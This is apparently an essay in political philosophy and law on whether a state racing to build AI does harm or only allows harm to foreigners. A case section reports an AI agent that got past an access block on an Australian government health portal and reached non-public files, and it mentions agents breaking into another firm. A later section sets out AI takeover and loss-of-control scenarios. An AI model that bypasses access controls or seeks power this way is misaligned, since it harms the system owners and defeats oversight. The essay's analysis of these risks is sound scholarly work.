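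Thomas Nagel is warier of what public roles do to the people who hold them. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, he accepts that acting in a role has some special status. But he thinks the sense of serving vast impersonal forces can make people feel released from moral restraints that still bind them, and he calls the mixture "heady and sometimes corrupting". Officials who believe their country is in a race it has to win can be tempted to feel released in this way.

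### Racing and restraint as packages

AI policy fits the picture of two packages fairly well. A racing package might contain subsidies for data centres, quick permits, controls on chip exports and light rules for domestic developers. A restraint package might contain licences for large training runs, inspectors, and a power to halt a dangerous model. Restraint also requires the state to act, and could easily keep more officials busy than racing does. The Casar-Sanders bill, for example, would achieve nothing unless somebody enforced it.

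If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, the argument for holding back loses its second premise, because a state that chooses restraint does more than allow the deaths that follow. It also loses the third, because doing harm is no harder for a state to justify than allowing it. The first premise, that racing does harm to foreigners, may still be true, but it no longer gives that harm extra weight. In the invented example, racing led to 1,000 expected deaths abroad and restraint to 5,000 at home. A death the state causes now counts the same as one it allows, so *w* is 1 and the state should race. Racing may even be its duty, since Sunstein and Vermeule hold that a government is obliged to adopt a deadly policy that saves enough lives.

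The same calculation can favour restraint, because it has to include compatriots who would die in the state's own accident. If the accident killed four million of them along with the million foreigners, racing would also lead to 5,000 expected deaths and would lose its advantage. Even if the accident killed only foreigners, the state would have an equally strict duty to hold back whenever the chance of attack was below 1 in 1,000.

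Nobody has reliable figures for these calculations. The deterrence studies may be weak, but they draw on decades of records of murders and executions. There is no comparable record of states being attacked because they lacked advanced AI. Sunstein and Vermeule say that a government should not ignore a significant possibility of saving many lives merely because reasonable doubts remain. They add that it should not commit what many consider a serious wrong on mere speculation. People who fear an accident and people who fear a rival can both appeal to this advice.

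### Killing on purpose

Steiker, an opponent of capital punishment, accepts that government is a special kind of moral agent, but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule are wrong to carry that idea over from civil regulation to criminal punishment. The state kills on purpose when it executes someone, but when it fails to deter a murder, it allows a death recklessly or at worst knowingly. She compares the state in the second case to a mother who fails to protect her child from a boyfriend who then murders the child. Because the mother had a duty to protect the child, she can't excuse herself by saying that she merely failed to act. But whether she is guilty of negligent homicide, manslaughter or murder depends on what she knew and wanted.

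Executions are also punishments, and a punishment can be unjust for reasons unrelated to the number of lives lost. Steiker warns that if only the totals mattered, a state might have to adopt punishments more brutal than execution, or harm an offender's innocent relatives, whenever this deterred enough crime. Blumenson (2007) similarly objects in *Killing in Good Conscience* that the logic that justifies one execution to prevent several murders would justify any injustice by the state that reduces similar injustices overall. People have used such reasoning to defend torture and detention without trial.

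These replies may successfully defend the case against the death penalty, but they do little to support the case against racing. Officials who race do not aim at deaths abroad, though they may knowingly accept a risk of them, and officials who hold back likewise accept a risk of deaths at home. Neither policy punishes anybody. In this respect AI policy is closer to civil regulation, where Steiker disagrees less with Sunstein and Vermeule, than to an execution. Her distinction would count against a state that released an AI system in order to kill people in a rival country.

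In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, Lee argues that Steiker's reply is incomplete even for killing on purpose. Suppose that only twenty Picassos survive, and that a friend has stolen nineteen of them and plans to take them out on a yacht in a storm. He will give them back if the owner of the last one destroys it. Destroying a painting on purpose is worse than being careless with one, yet the owner might be right to destroy it. Similarly, one can agree that some killings are worse than others without knowing the number that *w* was supposed to supply, which is how many deaths of the lesser kind would outweigh one of the worse kind.

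### Acting is not the same as doing harm

Sunstein and Vermeule attack the distinction between acts and omissions. Lee and Hosein both reply that Sunstein and Vermeule's opponents don't need it, because they can rely on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, which is different. People can do harm without performing an action, like Foot's actor who stays away from the theatre, and they can allow harm while acting, like the rescuer who drives past Charlie. Lee agrees that the distinction between acts and omissions is useless for judging governments, but thinks the distinction between doing and allowing still applies to them.

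*Doing, Allowing, and the State* applies this reply to an argument in Stephen Holmes and Sunstein's book on the cost of rights. To respect the right against wrongful imprisonment, the state has to write rules for arrest and trial, pay people to monitor whether the police follow them, and force its own officials to comply, even though the right seems to require only that it leave innocent people alone. Holmes and Sunstein conclude that the duty not to imprison innocent people does not differ in any important way from the duty to protect people from crime, since both require action and money.

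Hosein answers with the example of a driver who has accidentally steered onto the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. To avoid killing him, the driver must act by turning the wheel, and he may have to hit a wall and wreck the car he needed to save two other people. Killing the pedestrian would still be wrong. Someone who kills a person treats him just as badly however much effort it would have taken to avoid it. Likewise, a state does harm when it imprisons an innocent person and allows harm when it fails to stop a burglar, however much it spends on preventing either.

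For AI, this reply answers the objection that restraint itself takes a lot of government activity. A state that wants to be sure its own laboratories do not kill people abroad has to test models, inspect data centres and sometimes stop a project on which it has spent billions. Like the driver who turns the wheel, it acts to avoid doing harm. The state could have spent the money defending its citizens, and Hosein grants that people who lose protection in this way have a complaint. But their complaint is that the state failed to aid them, and on his view that weighs less than a complaint from people the state has harmed.

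Hosein also thinks that ordinary judgments about officials support the distinction. In the Driver case, it seems wrong even for a police officer or firefighter on duty, whose job is to rescue people, to run over the injured man to reach the five who are drowning. States act through such officials, so if the distinction binds them, it is hard to see why it should not bind the state. One could object that a cabinet choosing a policy for millions is in a different position from an officer on a road. Goodin's remarks about aggregates give this objection some force, but the cabinet's dependence on officers to carry out its decisions weakens it.

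### Deaths that another policy would have prevented

Sunstein and Vermeule could argue that a state that chooses Package A causes the extra murders. Hosein replies that the most anyone can say is that fewer people would have died if the state had acted otherwise. The same is true of a driver who stops for the man in the road. The five would have lived if the driver had kept going, but he did not kill them.

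A broader form of the causal argument holds that the state is so involved in everything that it shares responsibility for every killing. A higher cigarette tax, for example, changes where people shop and work, and so eventually affects who is in the wrong place when a murderer comes by. Hosein points out that churches, banks and sports clubs affect people's movements too. If one traveller accidentally trips another, who misses her flight and is murdered in the airport, she would have lived if she hadn't stumbled. But only the murderer killed her, because his free choice to kill came between the stumble and her death. Hosein thinks the free choices of killers limit a state's responsibility in the same way, unless the state is an accomplice, and that restrictions on self-defence don't change this.

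This reply strengthens the second premise. Suppose a state holds back and a rival attacks with systems that a domestic programme could have stopped. The victims would have lived if their government had raced, but the rival's leaders chose to attack, and their choice comes between the government's policy and the deaths. Hosein also says that a state without a seat-belt law is less responsible for the resulting deaths than if it had killed those people, partly because they chose not to wear a belt. This point transfers less well, because people who die in a rival's attack have made no comparable choice.

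The reply also makes the first premise harder to establish. Even if certain foreigners would have lived had a state not raced, it does not follow that the state killed them. A critic of racing must also show, for example, an unbroken causal chain from a state laboratory to deaths in a hospital abroad. In many plausible accidents, someone else's choice would come between the two, perhaps a thief's choice to copy the model or a private developer's choice to release it too early.

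Lee adds that Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proves too much. In 1995 Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and a later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next ten years to the repeal. If a policy that leads to more deaths is a killing, the federal government killed those people, and an absurdly low speed limit might be morally required. Sunstein and Vermeule partly answer this by saying that rejecting the distinction only begins the analysis, and that a highway project which will predictably kill some workers can be acceptable if its benefits are large enough. Their answer explains how the repeal could have been justified, but it doesn't make it natural to say that Congress killed 12,545 people. A state that holds back in AI has the same ground for denying that it kills the people a rival attacks.

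### When the agent is a protector

Lee nevertheless doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing is enough to defend limits on punishment, and argues from variations on an incident in the novel *Sophie's Choice*. A prison-camp guard tells Sophie that five children will go free if she shoots a prisoner called Bruno. If she refuses, the children stay in the camp, where they may well die. When the children are strangers, perhaps she must not shoot. When they are her own, Lee thinks her duty to protect them may outweigh her duty not to kill Bruno, and the case for shooting looks stronger still if Bruno has murdered her husband and escaped punishment. Lee concludes that the distinction matters most between strangers and matters less when the agent is supposed to protect the people in danger. One of a government's main tasks is to protect its citizens from harm, whether it comes from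 inside or outside the country.

This is the most serious challenge to the second and third premises because it does not depend on confusing acting with doing harm. But Lee's examples support racing less than they seem to. Lee also says that a father may not kill someone for his organs, even to save his own five dying children. People abroad who would die in an AI accident have murdered nobody, so they resemble the organ victim more than the guilty Bruno. Hosein goes further and denies that a special duty to protect one person can ever make it permissible to harm another in a way that would otherwise be wrong.

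Lee's own defence of limits on punishment starts from the state's exclusive power to punish people and condemn them as wrongdoers. In return for that power, the state must show that it has the right person and that the penalty fits the crime. A state racing to build AI has no such arrangement with foreigners. Foreigners don't vote for it or appeal to its courts, and the state doesn't undertake to protect them from one another. If anything limits what it may do to them, it must be something like the ordinary duty strangers have not to harm each other.

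### People the state does not govern

Sunstein and Vermeule take their main examples from within a single legal system. The condemned prisoner, the people an execution might deter, and their possible victims all live under the same government. In an AI race, a state governs its own citizens but not the foreigners it might endanger or the rival that might attack.

Parts of the argument do not seem to depend on that authority. A government always has some defence policy, just as it always has some policy on crime. In a footnote on pacifism, Sunstein and Vermeule observe that acts of war lead to deaths and that refusing to go to war often does too. They also list terrorism among the dangers for which "omission" is an inadequate excuse.

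But private people constantly choose between courses of action too. Someone who spends the afternoon gardening could have spent it raising money for a hospital, which might have saved a stranger's life. Sunstein and Vermeule are willing to suppose that the distinction holds for private people, so always having a choice cannot set governments apart. Governments differ because they have power over the people they regulate. If the argument were not restricted to those people, a government that could have spent more on malaria nets abroad would be no better than one that had killed the same number of foreigners. Some consequentialists would accept this, but Sunstein and Vermeule say that their case does not depend on consequentialism.

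Once the argument rests on a state's power over its subjects, it applies poorly to a rival's attack. The court that turns the homeowner away gives the factory a right to pollute, but a government that declines to build a powerful AI system gives its rival no right to attack. Unlike the monarch, who wrote her subjects' laws, it did not write the laws the rival's leaders live under. It may influence those leaders, because they consider an opponent's defences before they strike, but only in the sense that a householder who leaves a window open influences burglars.

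Part of Sunstein and Vermeule's account of domestic law does carry over to rivalry between states. Officials have a duty to protect citizens and no private freedom to weigh against it. A government that left its people exposed for no good reason would commit a grave wrong. But if a rival then attacked, the rival would still have done the killing, and the account does not show otherwise.

Their argument applies much better to the developers whom the state does govern. When a government licenses a training run, or leaves it legal, it decides what those developers may do to other people. Suppose a law barred companies from releasing any system that could disable hospitals at home, but not systems that could disable hospitals abroad. A government with this law would resemble the state that hardly punished the murder of African-Americans, and it could not easily claim that it had merely failed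 to prevent the resulting deaths. So an argument meant to free governments from the distinction may count more heavily against a state that races than against one that holds back. Hosein would object that failing to prohibit something is not the same as authorising it, especially when a government refrains out of respect for people's rights. But that would excuse the hospital law only if developers had a right to endanger strangers abroad, and it is hard to see where such a right would come from.

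## When private companies build the AI, does the state do the harm or allow it?

If a private company's AI system killed people abroad, a government that had been racing could say that the company killed them. The strength of that defense depends on what the government did for the company beforehand. It may have ordered the system, paid for it or found a site for it, or it may only have let the company build it.

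### When a government is an accomplice

A killer's free choice does not excuse a state that was his accomplice. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein says that someone shares responsibility for a wrong if he encourages it or deliberately supplies the means. His example is the Sudanese government, which armed the Janjaweed militia for its raids in Darfur. He admits that people disagree about which kinds of involvement make someone an accomplice.

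The Janjaweed meant to attack villages, whereas a developer that loses control of its system does not mean to hurt anyone. The developer's part in the harm therefore does less to relieve the government of responsibility. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose book on causation in the law Hosein cites, thought that a later act most clearly ends an earlier person's responsibility when the person doing it intends the harm. If I hand a lit firework to a drunk friend and he drops it in a crowd, his carelessness does not excuse me.

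Being an accomplice to harm is still not quite the same as doing it. Hosein imagines that the five people in Driver are drowning because he gave a villain the harpoon that punctured their raft. He is complicit and has an especially strong duty to save them, but he may not run over the man in the road to do so. So the duty to rescue people from a danger one helped create weighs less than the duty not to harm.

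In that example, the person has already handed over the harpoon, but a government still deciding whether to race has not yet done anything comparable. Suppose instead that the villain is blocking the road to the five and will move only in exchange for a harpoon, which he plans to use on a sixth person. Hosein does not discuss this case, but giving the villain the harpoon seems closer to running the man over than to leaving the five to drown. If so, the priority of negative duties also covers complicity, perhaps with a smaller *w*.

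### The tools of a racing state

A state most clearly does harm, rather than allowing it, when it builds the harmful system in its own laboratory, because no company's choice comes between the state and the harm. Commissioning a system is nearly the same. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security. A government that decides what a company makes, and for what purpose, crosses Hosein's line if that system causes the harm, but it does not become answerable for everything else the company makes. A legal study, *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, adds that a state can be responsible even before it uses a military system, if it fails to ensure during development or purchase that the system complies with international law.

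Funding is usually less direct. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about a tenth of Intel. It deliberately supplied Intel with the means to make chips, but other firms may or may not use those chips to train dangerous models, so the stake is too remote from any accident to make the government an accomplice. A grant to a developer on condition that it reach AGI before its Chinese competitors would be different, because the government would be paying the developer to hurry.

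A government that supplies land, power or chips commits less of its own money, but it can be closer to the dangerous work. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Whether this kind of help makes the government an accomplice depends on what Hosein means by "deliberately". He could mean that the supplier wants the wrong to happen, or only that it knows what the buyer will do. Criminal lawyers have long disagreed about whether knowledge is enough, as when a shopkeeper sells a crowbar to a man who has just announced a burglary, but only wants the money. If it is enough, a government that gives a site to a developer it knows to be cutting corners is an accomplice. If the supplier must also want the wrong, the government is not an accomplice, since no government wants an accident.

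Overriding local safety rules is harder to classify as doing or allowing harm. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to set up a Justice Department task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order repealed no law by itself. But if the task force got rid of a rule that would have prevented an accident, the federal government would have removed a barrier to harm, and on Woollard's account the classification depends partly on whose barrier it was. A Californian safety law belongs neither to the federal government nor to the foreigners it protects, so her account doesn't easily settle the question.

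One of Hosein's examples suggests that the state may be complicit. A man attacks you with a baseball bat, and someone else ties your hands so that you cannot parry the blows. The person who tied your hands is complicit in your broken legs. Hosein excuses a state's ordinary limits on self-defence because they apply fairly to everyone and make everyone safer. Foreigners get no such benefit when Washington stops California from regulating an AI laboratory. But Washington is restraining California, not the foreigners, so the closer comparison is with tying up a bystander who was about to step in. That still looks like complicity if Washington knows what California was going to do.

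A government can urge speed with almost no effort. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the audience that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Hosein counts encouragement as one of two routes to complicity, but he means encouraging the wrongful act, and nobody encouraged an accident. If the wrongful act is building recklessly, though, a speech against caution comes much closer to encouraging it. Developers also have commercial reasons to hurry, so a speech may change very little. Such a speech probably mattered less in 2025, when the companies wanted to go fast, than it would after September 2026, by which time their leaders had asked for a slower pace and the president had refused.

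A government that declines to regulate is at the far end. The Biden administration issued an order in 2023 to establish standards for AI development, and the Trump administration revoked it (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). Sunstein and Vermeule would treat the resulting freedom as something the government granted. Hosein holds that failing to prohibit an act does not authorise it, so on his view declining to regulate does not by itself amount to doing harm. Revoking a rule is more than never having made one, but the government revoked its own rule. That resembles Bob driving his own car out of the boulder's path, which Woollard classes as allowing harm.

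Racing states rarely use only one of these tools. A government that finds the site, removes the local inspector and tells the builder to hurry can hardly claim to be a bystander, even if none of these steps alone would make it an accomplice. But not every subsidy or permit is part of a race. A government that pays for a data centre without caring whether it opens before a rival's is not racing, and its responsibility for an accident there would depend on whether it took ordinary care.

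### When private conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission, a body of UN legal experts, set out the main rules for when a private person's conduct counts as a state's in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (Centre for International Law, 2001). A state commits a wrong when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its organs always counts as the state's, and so does that of a company it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. This holds even if they disobey instructions, so a state laboratory's conduct would still count if its staff had broken the rules.

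Other private conduct counts as the state's only if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. This test is narrower than Hosein's. Ordering a company to run a particular system would meet the articles' test, but funding, land and encouragement normally would not. The articles' rule about aiding a wrong applies only to aid given to another state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' crimes to the United States. It held that the support itself was unlawful.

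A racing state that did break an obligation might plead necessity, arguing that a rival left it no choice. The articles allow this plea only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it affects. A state that helped create the peril cannot use the plea.

### The duty to prevent harm from one's own territory

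A state can also be held responsible for harm done by private companies because it failed to control them. The idea goes back to a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms across the border in the United States. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible, on the principle that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" so as to cause serious injury by fumes in another. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors had died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible, without needing to show that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

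Lawyers call the standard in such cases due diligence, the care one can reasonably expect of a state. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), finds two conditions in the Corfu Channel judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it. The danger's presence on a state's territory does not by itself prove that the state knows about it.

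The court applied this duty to greenhouse gases in July 2025, in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). Some governments had argued that they could not be held responsible for private emissions. The court replied that states must regulate private companies as a matter of due diligence. A state that fails to do so is responsible for its own failure, even if the company's conduct is not attributed to it. The court also held that licensing fossil fuel exploration or subsidising fossil fuels may be part of such a failure. States need laws, monitoring and enforcement, and must take more care the more probable and serious the harm is.

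In law, a state can wrong foreigners simply by failing to act. Under the 2001 articles, a state with a duty to prevent an event is in breach once the event occurs. The court added that a state can be found responsible without proof that its wrongful act caused damage, although a claim for reparation requires that proof. A moral philosopher may therefore be right to class the failure to regulate as merely allowing harm and still underestimate the wrong.

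The duty is still consistent with the distinction between doing and allowing harm, because it covers dangers from a state's own territory or control and does not oblige a state to rescue foreigners from dangers that arise elsewhere. Similarly, a man whose dog gets out through a gate he left open and bites a neighbour has not inflicted the injury himself, but the neighbour has a stronger complaint against him than against a passer-by who failed to catch a stray. This helps the first premise of the case against racing even where the company's choice breaks the causal chain, because the foreigners are asking the racing state to contain a danger within its own territory or control, not to give them aid.

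Still, the duty is weaker than a ban on racing. Due diligence requires a state to try to prevent harm, not to succeed, so a state with strict rules and good inspectors could speed up AI development and still comply. The duty conflicts with racing to the extent that racing means dropping such rules, as the definition in *Against racing to AGI* suggests it does.

### Does the duty cover AI?

The 2025 opinion, on climate, is not binding either, although Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on states' climate-related obligations* calls it highly persuasive and notes that all fifteen judges supported it. The court could rely on a large body of accepted science about emissions, but nothing comparable exists for the chance that an AI system escapes control.

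Druzin and colleagues try to fill this gap with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that it has become a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They concede that there is no agreement on how large the risk is, but they think the size of the possible loss is enough to create this obligation.

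Their argument depends on a principle whose legal status, they acknowledge, lawyers still debate. It also has trouble covering foreigners, because human rights treaties mainly oblige a state towards people within its jurisdiction. If AI could kill everyone, the treaties would apply because the state's own citizens would be among the dead. They apply less clearly to an accident that kills only people abroad, where the older duty from Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel seems the better basis.

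Even the older duty is disputed when applied to computer networks. UN expert groups agreed in 2015 and 2021, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. UNIDIR reports that states still disagree about whether a binding duty exists, how much a state must know and how serious the harm must be. The International Law Commission has taken up due diligence as a separate topic, and the first report on it appeared in April 2026. A commentary at Just Security says only that international law "arguably" requires states to exercise care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. If there is no such duty, a foreign victim has little recourse in international law, because, as the Partnership on AI points out, it does not bind companies directly.

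### An American agent on an Australian health portal

In June 2026, while evaluating an unreleased model, OpenAI had an agent research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It went to a government website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it bypassed a block on some of the data and reached files that were not public. The Australian records date this to early on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in California.

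The damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and told Information Age that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Nobody lost life or health, so the priority of negative duties hardly applies to the incident. But it is a well-documented case of a company's system crossing a border, and the same questions would arise if another agent disabled a hospital.

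OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off address of the agency responsible for Medicare, where nobody noticed the message until the following afternoon. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September and complained about the delay. On 6 October the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and said the response "was not good enough" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

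OpenAI did the harm in June, because it built the agent, gave it a task and ran it with weaker safeguards. Kwon called the breach accidental, but people can do harm by accident. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and if that were a free choice in Hosein's sense, OpenAI might not count as having done the harm. But Hosein makes this exception for free choices because we can hold the chooser responsible, and nobody can hold this agent responsible. The weakness in the portal was still there during the four weeks of silence from August to September, and if a criminal had used it then, OpenAI would have allowed that harm rather than done it.

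There is no public evidence that the US government ordered the evaluation, paid for it or knew about it beforehand. It had urged developers to win the race, but that does not amount to encouraging them to test agents carelessly on other people's websites. Nor had it authorised the breach. American law makes it a crime to break into computers intentionally, including many abroad, although that law is hard to apply when no human intended the break-in. No federal law specified how developers should contain an agent during a test, and the 2023 order would not have forbidden this test. By Hosein's test, Washington allowed the breach and was not an accomplice in it.

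A legal claim against the United States would probably fail too, even if due diligence binds states online. The harm was small, and the UN experts did not expect governments to monitor everything that happens on their networks. In June, the US government could plausibly say it did not know that a routine evaluation might lead to access to a foreign government's files.

A state could not now claim to be unaware of the risk. In July OpenAI's agents hacked the American technology firm Hugging Face, and by October the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of such incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. The United States has a voluntary accord, but the care that the International Court of Justice described for emissions includes legislation and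 enforcement.

American pressure on Australia to weaken such rules would be more serious. The US government has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Safety rules that Australians made for their own protection belong to them much as Victor's car belongs to Victor, so on Woollard's account the United States would be doing harm if it removed them. In practice it could only press Australia to remove them, and Australia's own decision to give way would come between that pressure and any later accident.

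## Does racing do harm to people abroad when it only raises a risk?

The breach of the Australian portal happened, so we can ask who did it. Most of the dangers that worry critics of racing have not happened and may never. A government could therefore argue that its policy only makes a disaster somewhat more likely, and that raising the risk of harm is a way of allowing it rather than doing it.

The probability of a harm doesn't determine whether an agent does it or merely allows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poisoner who adds small quantities of poison to her victim's meals. He has a 20% chance of surviving, but if he dies, she has killed him. If only one person can water a plant and she does nothing, its death is certain, yet she has only let it die. In the invented example, the chance of an accident abroad was 1 in 1,000. Such low odds affect how much the danger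 should count, but if the accident happened, the state could not excuse itself by saying it had been unlucky.

In the other 999 cases nobody abroad dies, and it is less clear what foreigners could complain of.

### When nothing happens

Under the ordinary rule of negligence law, someone who exposes others to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk is liable only if actual damage follows. Adar and Perry (2023) argue against this rule in *Negligence Without Harm*. Whatever its merits in court, a government can't use it to decide whether to race, because the decision comes before anyone knows whether harm will result. As Fried (2012) explains in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, imposing a risk and causing a harm are often the same conduct, seen before and after the event, so asking whether harm occurred can't separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

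Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends strong rights against interference, admitted that it is unclear how such rights apply to risk. If they ruled out every act that might injure someone, nobody could drive a car, but if they ruled out only acts sure to injure someone, a man could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. Nozick asked how unlikely a harm must be before risking it no longer violates rights. He suggested that the threshold might be lower for worse harms, but found no principled way to set it. He also considered allowing people to put others at risk if they compensate those they injure, or everyone they endanger.

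Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote about everyday risks, such as the tiny chance that someone who lights a gas stove will blow up the neighbours. It would be wrong to kill a neighbour in order to make coffee, but lighting the stove to make it seems permissible. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), she denied that people have a right against every risk of harm that others impose on them. McCarthy, whom *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* cites, argues that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even if it harms nobody. The same paper mentions two accounts of what it is to wrong someone. One is violating her right, and the other is failing to treat her as someone to whom a justification is owed. A reckless act could apparently do either without injuring her.

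If small risks are permissible and large ones are not, it matters how one measures them. The invented accident has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths abroad. Spread over roughly eight billion people, that is a chance of about 1 in 8 million for each person, which is closer to the risk in the stove example than to Russian roulette. If the million possible victims all lived in one known city, each would face a chance of 1 in 1,000.

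In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) use an example that shows why the risk to each individual can't be all that matters. Pressing a button brings you a modest benefit and might kill one person, with a probability just below the level you think you may ignore. You then learn that it might kill a million people with the same probability. They think you clearly have to reconsider. But if the button would kill either all of the million or none, each of them faces the same risk as the one person did, so someone who looked only at individual risks would see no reason to reconsider.

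They prefer a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. It ranks the possible outcomes, counting an outcome as worse if the agent does the harm than if he allows it, and then weights each outcome by its probability. In the invented example, this meant multiplying 1,000 expected deaths by *w*. On this approach, the case against racing depends on how much of the danger is a danger of *doing* harm, not on whether a risk is itself a harm.

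### Five routes to catastrophe

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could lead to catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. They take the five from hypotheses in earlier work and don't assign them probabilities. All five depend on large advances in AI, but their other assumptions differ, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

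The best-known risk is a takeover by misaligned AI, in which developers create systems whose goals conflict with human values, and the systems seek power and resources because these are useful for almost any goal. If a state laboratory released such a system, the state would have initiated the harmful sequence. An example that MacAskill and Mogensen take from Frances Kamm suggests that the system's own decisions would not come between the release and the deaths in the way that a thief's decisions would. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with an on-board AI that will run over anyone in its way if this saves a greater number of patients inside, and nobody can stop it. MacAskill and Mogensen think the town is not permitted to use the ambulance, for the same reason that a driver is not permitted to run over the man lying in the road, even though no person would decide on any particular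 death.

If a private company had built the escaped system, the state's part would depend on whether it was an accomplice. If the rival had built it, the state would at most have failed to prevent the takeover. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and reached files on the Australian portal, make the beginning of this route more believable, because the agents did things that no user had intended. But the incidents fell far short of a takeover, and we can't use them to work out how probable one is.

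Another route to harm is misuse, in which a person or group that controls AGI uses it to dominate the world. A government that won the race and then did this would be doing harm on purpose. The case is harder if someone steals the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies reach level two or three, and only level five would keep out a determined, well-funded state. If thieves used a stolen model to kill people, the racing state would have contributed to the deaths only through the thieves' choice, and on Hosein's account only the thieves would be killers.

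MacAskill and Mogensen think that you can do harm even when the harm depends on another person's choice. In their example, a dealer can sell weapons to a dictatorship that he knows will use them to murder civilians. He ought to refuse, and they argue that the priority of negative duties can explain this only if the sale would actively involve him in the murders. That seems right about a dealer who makes the sale, but a state whose model is stolen has sold nothing. It is more like a man who builds a bomb and keeps it in an unlocked shed. Enabling is the closest of Foot's categories, though it leaves out the fact that he made the bomb.

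A preventive war would begin because one country feared that another was about to get AGI. If the racing state attacked to protect its lead, it would initiate the harm. If the rival attacked first, the rival's leaders would have chosen war, and the racing state would have given them a motive without doing the killing.

Racing could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which works because each side could still retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that AI will make hidden submarines and missiles easier to find and leave leaders less time to decide. A state that made its rival's submarines easy to find would remove a barrier to war. That barrier belongs to the rival and protects its citizens, so on Woollard's account the state would be doing them harm if it then attacked, and perhaps even if a third country did. It is harder to say who owns the protection that deterrence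 gives to neutral countries. As reported, the November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions would not stop either side from looking for the other's submarines.

Cumulative breakdown has no obvious starting point. Rapid advances cause one disruption after another, each leaving institutions less able to cope with the next, until the institutions fail together. A racing state adds to a process that other governments, companies and users also keep going. This resembles what Foot calls sustaining a sequence, which she counts as doing harm. But many other choices, most of them innocent, lie between a subsidy in Washington and the collapse of a health service in Kenya, and nobody could say which deaths the subsidy caused. Racing also leaves societies less time to adapt, and in that respect it is more like enabling harm.

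The fifth route is a gradual loss of control. Each AI system does what its users want, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions, until society no longer responds to human wishes. The intervening choices include the victims' own, as when motorists don't wear seat belts. A racing state mostly fails to prevent this outcome, although it adds to the competitive pressure. But someone who never wanted the systems, and lost his livelihood to a neighbour who did, can reasonably deny that he chose any of this.

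Apart from deliberate misuse and a first strike, the takeover is the route by which a racing state would most clearly do harm. It is also the only route that technical work on alignment, which means making AI systems act as their designers and users intend, would close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the other four don't depend on the AI being misaligned. A state that raced and solved alignment would therefore remove much of the danger to which *w* applies most clearly. Most of the routes on the list would remain, and the objection to those would depend more on how many people died than on who killed them.

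### The paralysis argument

If a state should avoid even a small risk of doing harm, it might not be allowed to do anything at all. MacAskill and Mogensen raise this worry against anyone who accepts the priority of negative duties. Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket and slightly delays the traffic. If someone she delays conceives a child that day, a difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do can be traced back to the drive, including any fatal road accidents they cause. Over the centuries the drive will probably cause many deaths and prevent about as many.

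Most people who think doing harm is worse than allowing it also think it is worse to harm someone than it is good to benefit someone equally. If so, the deaths that a trip to the supermarket prevents don't cancel the deaths it causes. MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate this with enchanted dice. If you roll them, you get a dollar, but a low total will save a life and a high one will kill somebody. It seems you may not roll, although the chances are even. Going to the supermarket is much like rolling the dice. If you stay at home, people will die in future accidents too, but you will only have allowed their deaths. It follows that everyone should do as little as possible, which MacAskill and Mogensen consider absurd. They conclude that something in the usual view must be wrong.

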